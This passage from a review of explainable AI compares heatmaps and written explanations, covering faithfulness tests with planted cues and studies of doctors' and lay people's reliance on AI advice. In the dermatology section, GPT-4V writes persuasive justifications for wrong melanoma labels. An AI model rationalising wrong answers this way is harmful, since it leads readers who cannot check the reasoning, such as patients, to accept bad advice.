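5. It selects up to three that give a confident new prediction, keep the numbers similar to the original, and differ from one another.

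One of DeX's explanations for a photograph of a driving licence was "license, woman, issuing agency". For 99.4 percent of correctly classified private photographs in PrivacyAlert and 92 percent in VISPR, DeX found at least one combination that changed the label.

These figures are less impressive because DeX makes many attempts per photograph. Ten tags give 175 combinations, and only one has to change the label. When Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random changes per photograph, at least one changed the label for 22 percent of photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46 percent in VISPR. When they required a confidence of 0.7 in the new label, the figures for random changes fell to 3 and 26 percent, while DeX's remained high. Subtracting tags therefore changes the label for many more photographs than random changes do, especially in PrivacyAlert. A stricter control would subtract irrelevant phrases,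 such as "bicycle" from a photograph with no bicycle.

It is also unclear what each subtraction removes. Subtracting "baby" also made the numbers less similar to "one year old", which is reasonable but makes it hard for the test to separate related elements. When an independent image tagger was run on the photographs, it found only 75 to 77 percent of the tags from the explanations. For a picture of six people around a table, the language model extracted "dining table" and "backpacks" but not "people", so DeX couldn't test the most obvious reason for the label.

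### Planted cues

The tests described so far lack a known right answer. Researchers can create one by planting a cue in the training data and confirming that the classifier relies on it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text. They made each dataset 20 percent larger by adding examples in which artificial words determined the label. The cue was a single word, a word that determined the label only when a second word was present, or a pair of words whose order determined the label.

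Classifiers trained with the cues were at least 99.7 percent accurate on test texts whose labels depended only on the cue. Classifiers trained without them got 50 percent, so nothing else in the texts gave away the answer. The researchers then measured precision, which is the share of the cue's words among the top-scoring words (the top one for a single-word cue and the top two for the others). These are the results on short film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word:

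| Method | Network | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size of gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| size of gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for one network can be among the worst for another, and a method that finds a single-word cue may miss a two-word cue. Each result comes from a single training run, but many of the gaps are large. A developer who suspects a certain kind of cue can plant a similar one in the same type of network and see which method finds it. Real cues may be harder to find, because they are rarely perfect predictors made of words that occur nowhere else.

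Adebayo and colleagues used a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background in their 2022 study of planted cues in images. They measured a classifier's reliance on a cue by adding it to images the classifier had not assigned to the associated class. If adding a tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 into that class, the score is 0.9. They counted a classifier as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every cue and class.

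They then compared the explanations of both kinds of classifier in three situations:

- The picture contains the cue and the classifier relies on it. The explanation should identify the cue.
- The picture doesn't contain the cue. If both classifiers get similar explanations, a developer with only ordinary pictures has no warning.
- The picture contains the cue but the classifier ignores it. An explanation that still identifies the cue is a false alarm.

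Heatmaps and TCAV both detected visible cues in the first situation, when the tester already knew what to look for. The missed cues and false alarms described earlier occurred in the other two situations.

### Agreement with people

Comparing an explanation with what people marked as relevant is often easier than intervening on the classifier, but it measures how plausible the explanation seems to people, not whether it is true of the classifier. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the surname "Kolstad". In a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of its 13 appearances were in posts about electronics, so a classifier could easily learn it as a sign of that topic. One explanation method highlighted the name, but the annotator hadn't marked it. If the classifier did use the name,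 comparing the explanation with the annotations would count a correct highlight as an error.

Comparisons with people's outlines of objects in images, or with human captions, have the same weakness.

Poerner and colleagues propose a test that needs no annotators. They combine ten sentences at a time from different documents and classify the resulting text. An explanation succeeds if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class. For an LSTM on newsgroup posts, layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded 79 percent of the time, the size of the gradient 25 percent and random choice 22 percent. For a convolutional network, the size of the gradient succeeded 79 percent of the time. Unlike tests that delete words, this one keeps sentences intact. However, a document's class is only an approximate guide to which words are relevant, since a favourable review can contain an unfavourable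 sentence.

### Scoring heatmaps and sentences together

We can score a heatmap and a sentence on the same scale by counting how many of the classifier's responses each correctly predicts. For the first review classifier, we can test five changes to the burger review: removing each of its four words in turn, and replacing "tasty" with "delicious". For each change, we use the explanation to predict whether the classifier's score rises, falls or stays the same. A random guess is right a third of the time, so an explanation gets a third of a point wherever it gives no prediction.

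| Explanation | Predictions | Correct | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heatmap of Shapley values | 4 | 4 | 4.33 |
| "Favourable, because the word 'tasty' occurs" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Favourable, because the reviewer praised the food" | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "Favourable, because of its wording" | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |

The heatmap doesn't indicate how "delicious" would affect the score. The sentence about the word "tasty" correctly implies that the score would fall, and the sentence about praise wrongly implies that it would stay the same. The vague sentence does no better than guessing. If we counted only errors, the vague sentence would look as good as the heatmap, because it never makes a prediction that could be wrong.

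Both kinds of explanation are scored on the same scale, but which one scores higher depends on the changes chosen. Four of these five changes are deletions, which suit a heatmap. If the changes instead replaced "tasty" with synonyms, the sentence about the word would score much higher. For a photograph of a zebra, covering regions would favour a heatmap, while removing the stripes but keeping the outline would favour a sentence that mentions stripes. A fair comparison should therefore use the changes that matter to the person who wants the explanation, chosen before anyone sees the explanations.

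Someone also has to turn each sentence into predictions. A generous reader might decide that "praised the food" meant the word "tasty", especially after seeing the results. Using readers who don't know the results helps, but they may still guess correctly from general knowledge. To account for this in their study of language models' explanations, Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the explanation and counted only the improvement.

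## How the two kinds of explanation affect people's judgement

Some experiments with human readers measure whether people make better decisions when a classifier's advice comes with an explanation. Others measure whether people can predict the classifier's output on new inputs, which tests whether they understand it. An explanation can help with one of these tasks without helping with the other. A doctor might learn from an explanation that an irregular border suggests skin cancer, and so make better diagnoses, without knowing whether the classifier responds to borders at all. Someone who knows the review classifier's formula can predict every score without being able to tell whether the restaurant is good.

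The main danger in decision-making is overreliance, or accepting a classifier's advice when it is wrong. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive will increase overreliance, but it will also lead people to accept more correct advice. If the classifier is usually right, people's average accuracy will rise and the explanation will look helpful. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

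### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps and text directly. They asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the classifier was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, a written explanation, or nothing more.

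On average, the classifier's advice raised accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 percent. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points:

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| with heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| with text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped people more when the classifier was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if the explanations made people defer more to the classifier without helping them spot its errors. The heatmap made little difference in either case. When the classifier was wrong, text caused a significantly larger loss than the prediction alone, but the overall differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

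GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the text. It received the classifier's label with instructions to explain it, so it justified wrong labels as well as right ones. When the classifier labelled one harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Lay people also had trouble telling good text from bad. When the classifier was right, text's advantage over the other kinds of explanation was more noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated as low in quality.

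The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without AI, their first diagnosis was correct 11.5 percent of the time. Advice raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone raised it most, by about 26 points, and text raised it least, by about 18, but this difference was not statistically significant. Incorrect advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

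Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. It probably does to some extent, but an accuracy of 11.5 percent also can't fall much, because a doctor who was already going to be wrong scores no worse by accepting a different wrong diagnosis. The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students and found more deferential participants among them than among the doctors, which supports their conclusion. However, they counted people as deferential if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, and on such a hard task that must include many people who made their own mistakes.

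More doctors deferred to the AI's suggestion when they saw it before making their own diagnosis, and the increase was largest with text explanations, at 19 points. But doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with text explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Accounts from two of the researchers' universities match the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives the same gain of about 13 percent and loss of about 21 percent for lay people who read text. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from text.

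### Chest X-rays and the correctness of explanations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with the AI's suggestions: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 70 percent of the time.

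Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, though, people who saw only text were 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a heatmap. So text alone led to overreliance on the AI, and adding a heatmap reduced it.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct. This differs from faithfulness, because a medically correct sentence may have nothing to do with how the classifier chose its label. It also differs from the correctness of the advice. For example, a sentence might accurately describe a hazy patch in the lung even though the suggested cause is wrong. Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations as follows:

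| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| less correct explanation | revealing: its errors warn the reader | confusing: its errors cast doubt on good advice |
| more correct explanation | misleading: it lends support to bad advice | convincing: it lends support to good advice |

Explanations helped when their correctness matched that of the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases. In those cases, people who saw text with a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than those who saw only text. In the other two cases, explanations generally did harm. Accuracy depended less on this match when people saw only text, apparently because they tended to agree with the AI even when the sentence contained errors. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively correct sentence, people who saw only text were 10.1 points more likely to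 agree with it than those who saw no explanation.

A developer who makes the explanations more medically accurate without improving the classifier could therefore make its mistakes harder to catch.

The heatmap may have helped by giving readers a second chance to notice a problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people were more likely to question the AI when its text and its visual explanation conflicted. In that research, incorrect visual cues were often more persuasive than incorrect text, and the two together could doubly mislead people. Combining text with a visual explanation is therefore safer only if they don't both contain the same mistake.

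### Heatmaps for mammograms and marked regions for moles

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues found a much larger benefit from heatmaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first without AI, then with AI advice, and finally with both advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale for grading suspicion of cancer.

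When radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36.1 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.8 percent with them. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 33.9 percent of cases without heatmaps and 17.2 percent with them. The least experienced radiologists improved most, but the most experienced still followed about one altered recommendation in six.

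The heatmaps may not account for all of the improvement. Everyone used them in the last phase, after two earlier rounds with the same mammograms, so practice could explain part of it. The alteration might also have made the errors unusually easy to detect. If the heatmaps still reflected the classifier's original calculation, they could have conflicted with the altered advice, whereas a classifier that makes a real mistake may produce a heatmap that fits the mistake. The same heatmap method did not protect Xu and colleagues' lay participants, who presumably knew less about what a suspicious region looks like.

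Other researchers gave dermatologists text and marked regions together. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles) of 79.9 percent with AI advice alone and 82.7 percent when explanations were added. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised trust and confidence. Because the text and regions always appeared together, neither study can show which of them caused the effects.

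### Text that improved decisions

Text explanations don't always cause overreliance. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short patient history. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

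Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI and 7.2 points compared with the plain diagnosis. The researchers think the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was correct, but their figures only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it in about 30 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning, no better than the 25 to 31 percent with the plain diagnosis. With the list of five, they followed GPT-4's wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

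Some of the benefit came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a plain diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It had no significant effect when the analysis was limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded many cases where advice could make a difference.

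Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, provide better evidence that text can help people catch errors. They gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and was right on six of the ten. The figures are percentages:

| What people saw | Accepted a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Overall accuracy |
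|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the 60 percent that ChatGPT-5 scored alone, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. Each group had only 20 people.

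The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Accuracy was 24.6 percent without AI and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with it. Adding text, a heatmap or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. People who read text corrected only 16.2 percent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5 percent for people who saw probabilities, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The text and the heatmaps came from different AI models, so any difference between their effects may be due to the models rather than the type of explanation.

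In other experiments, text had little effect on overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that text raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with text (37.7 percent) as without it (40.0 percent). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in overreliance between people who read explanations and people who didn't, although the readers reported using them.

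### Why the results differ

An explanation's effect depends partly on how well readers can check it. A doctor can check a sentence about a mole against years of training, while a lay person may be learning from that sentence what melanoma looks like. But medical training alone isn't enough, since Kayser and colleagues' participants had it and still relied too much on text. Familiarity with AI seems to matter too. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI switched to its wrong suggestion in 73.3 percent of cases when the suggestion came with a text explanation. People with experience were most often misled by bar charts, in 59.0 percent of cases. The researchers present these figures as descriptive, without a statistical test.

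The task also affects what readers can check. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is in the text, so a careful reader can find the faulty step in an argument. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border still has to judge whether it is irregular enough to matter. This difference can't fully account for the results, because the experts' explanations of the LSAT questions were just as checkable as ChatGPT-5's but helped much less.

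The same reaction to a classifier's advice can help or harm people's judgement, depending on how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose Xu and colleagues' lay participants had reacted the same way to a classifier that was right only half the time. Advice with text would then have changed their accuracy by 0.5 × 13.4 − 0.5 × 21.1, a loss of about 3.9 points instead of a gain of 7.7. The prediction alone would have lowered it by 3 points. People might trust a worse classifier less, but only if they knew it was worse.

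Finally, the studies differed in where the text came from. In the skin study, a separate language model justified whatever label it received. In the X-ray study, the text generator had learned from sentences in radiology reports and wrote its explanation after receiving the label. Neither text had to reflect what the classifier's decision depended on, and if the label was wrong, the text would still argue for it. In the LSAT study and the radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues, the model that chose the answer also wrote the explanation. Such text can be unfaithful too, but a mistake in the model's reasoning may appear in it.

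These experiments show that fluent justifications can cause overreliance, especially among people who can't check them. None of the experiments varied the source of the text while keeping the task and the readers the same, so they don't show whether a sentence reporting what the classifier actually used would have the same effect.

### Preference and performance

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. On average, Kayser and colleagues' participants ranked text alone first and heatmaps alone last, below no explanation. They also judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the AI was wrong, participants did worst with text alone.

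Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent when they worked alone, 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

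### Predicting the classifier's output

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two ways to test whether people understand a classifier. In *forward simulation*, people predict the classifier's output for a new input. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see an input, the classifier's output and an explanation, and then predict the output after a change to the input. For the burger review, they might have to predict the score without "rude". Hase and Bansal first measured how well people predicted without explanations, to isolate the explanations' effect. People rated one kind of explanation, which combined several methods, among the best in quality, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions.

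In these tests, people have to predict the classifier's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) distinguishes this task from predicting the correct answer, which is closer to what the medical studies measured.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran forward simulation with 1,150 people. Participants first studied images with the classifier's decisions and heatmaps, then predicted its decisions for new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps at this stage matters because an explanation can give away the output, as Park and colleagues' sentences about images probably did. The researchers then calculated

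usefulness = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

and combined the results of three sessions. For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM scored 1.34, so people trained with it were right about a third more often than people trained without heatmaps. As a control, some participants trained with a map that marked visually prominent areas and contained no information about the classifier.

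| Task | Control map | Least useful heatmap | Most useful heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.34 |
| types of leaf | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet photographs, half of them misclassified | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Heatmaps helped most when the classifier relied on the background, because people only had to notice that the marked area was snow or grass. On the ImageNet photographs, none of the heatmap methods was better than giving no explanation. Automated measures of faithfulness didn't predict which heatmaps would help people. Measures of how complex a heatmap looked, or how hard it was to tell what it highlighted, predicted failures better.

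*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) suggests that heatmaps fail on harder tasks because they show where a classifier responds but not what it detects there. This motivated CRAFT, which adds patterns that people can name. But adding these patterns isn't always enough. In the same kind of test, CRAFT didn't help people predict how a classifier would label foxes.

Readers also have to recognise the concepts in an explanation before they can use them. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests this by asking people to find 8, 16 or 32 concepts in a picture and then predict the classifier's output. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues gave 24 people mock explanations of a bird classifier, and 16 found the ordinary concept explanations confusing. Participants found it easier to connect pixels with meanings when they could point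 at part of a heatmap to see its name, or at a concept to see its location.

Participants could also edit the picture, for example by changing the colour of a wing, and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Twelve people found this overwhelming, but six of the people who had been confused by the concept explanations used the edits to work out what the explanations meant. In most trials, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying the next.
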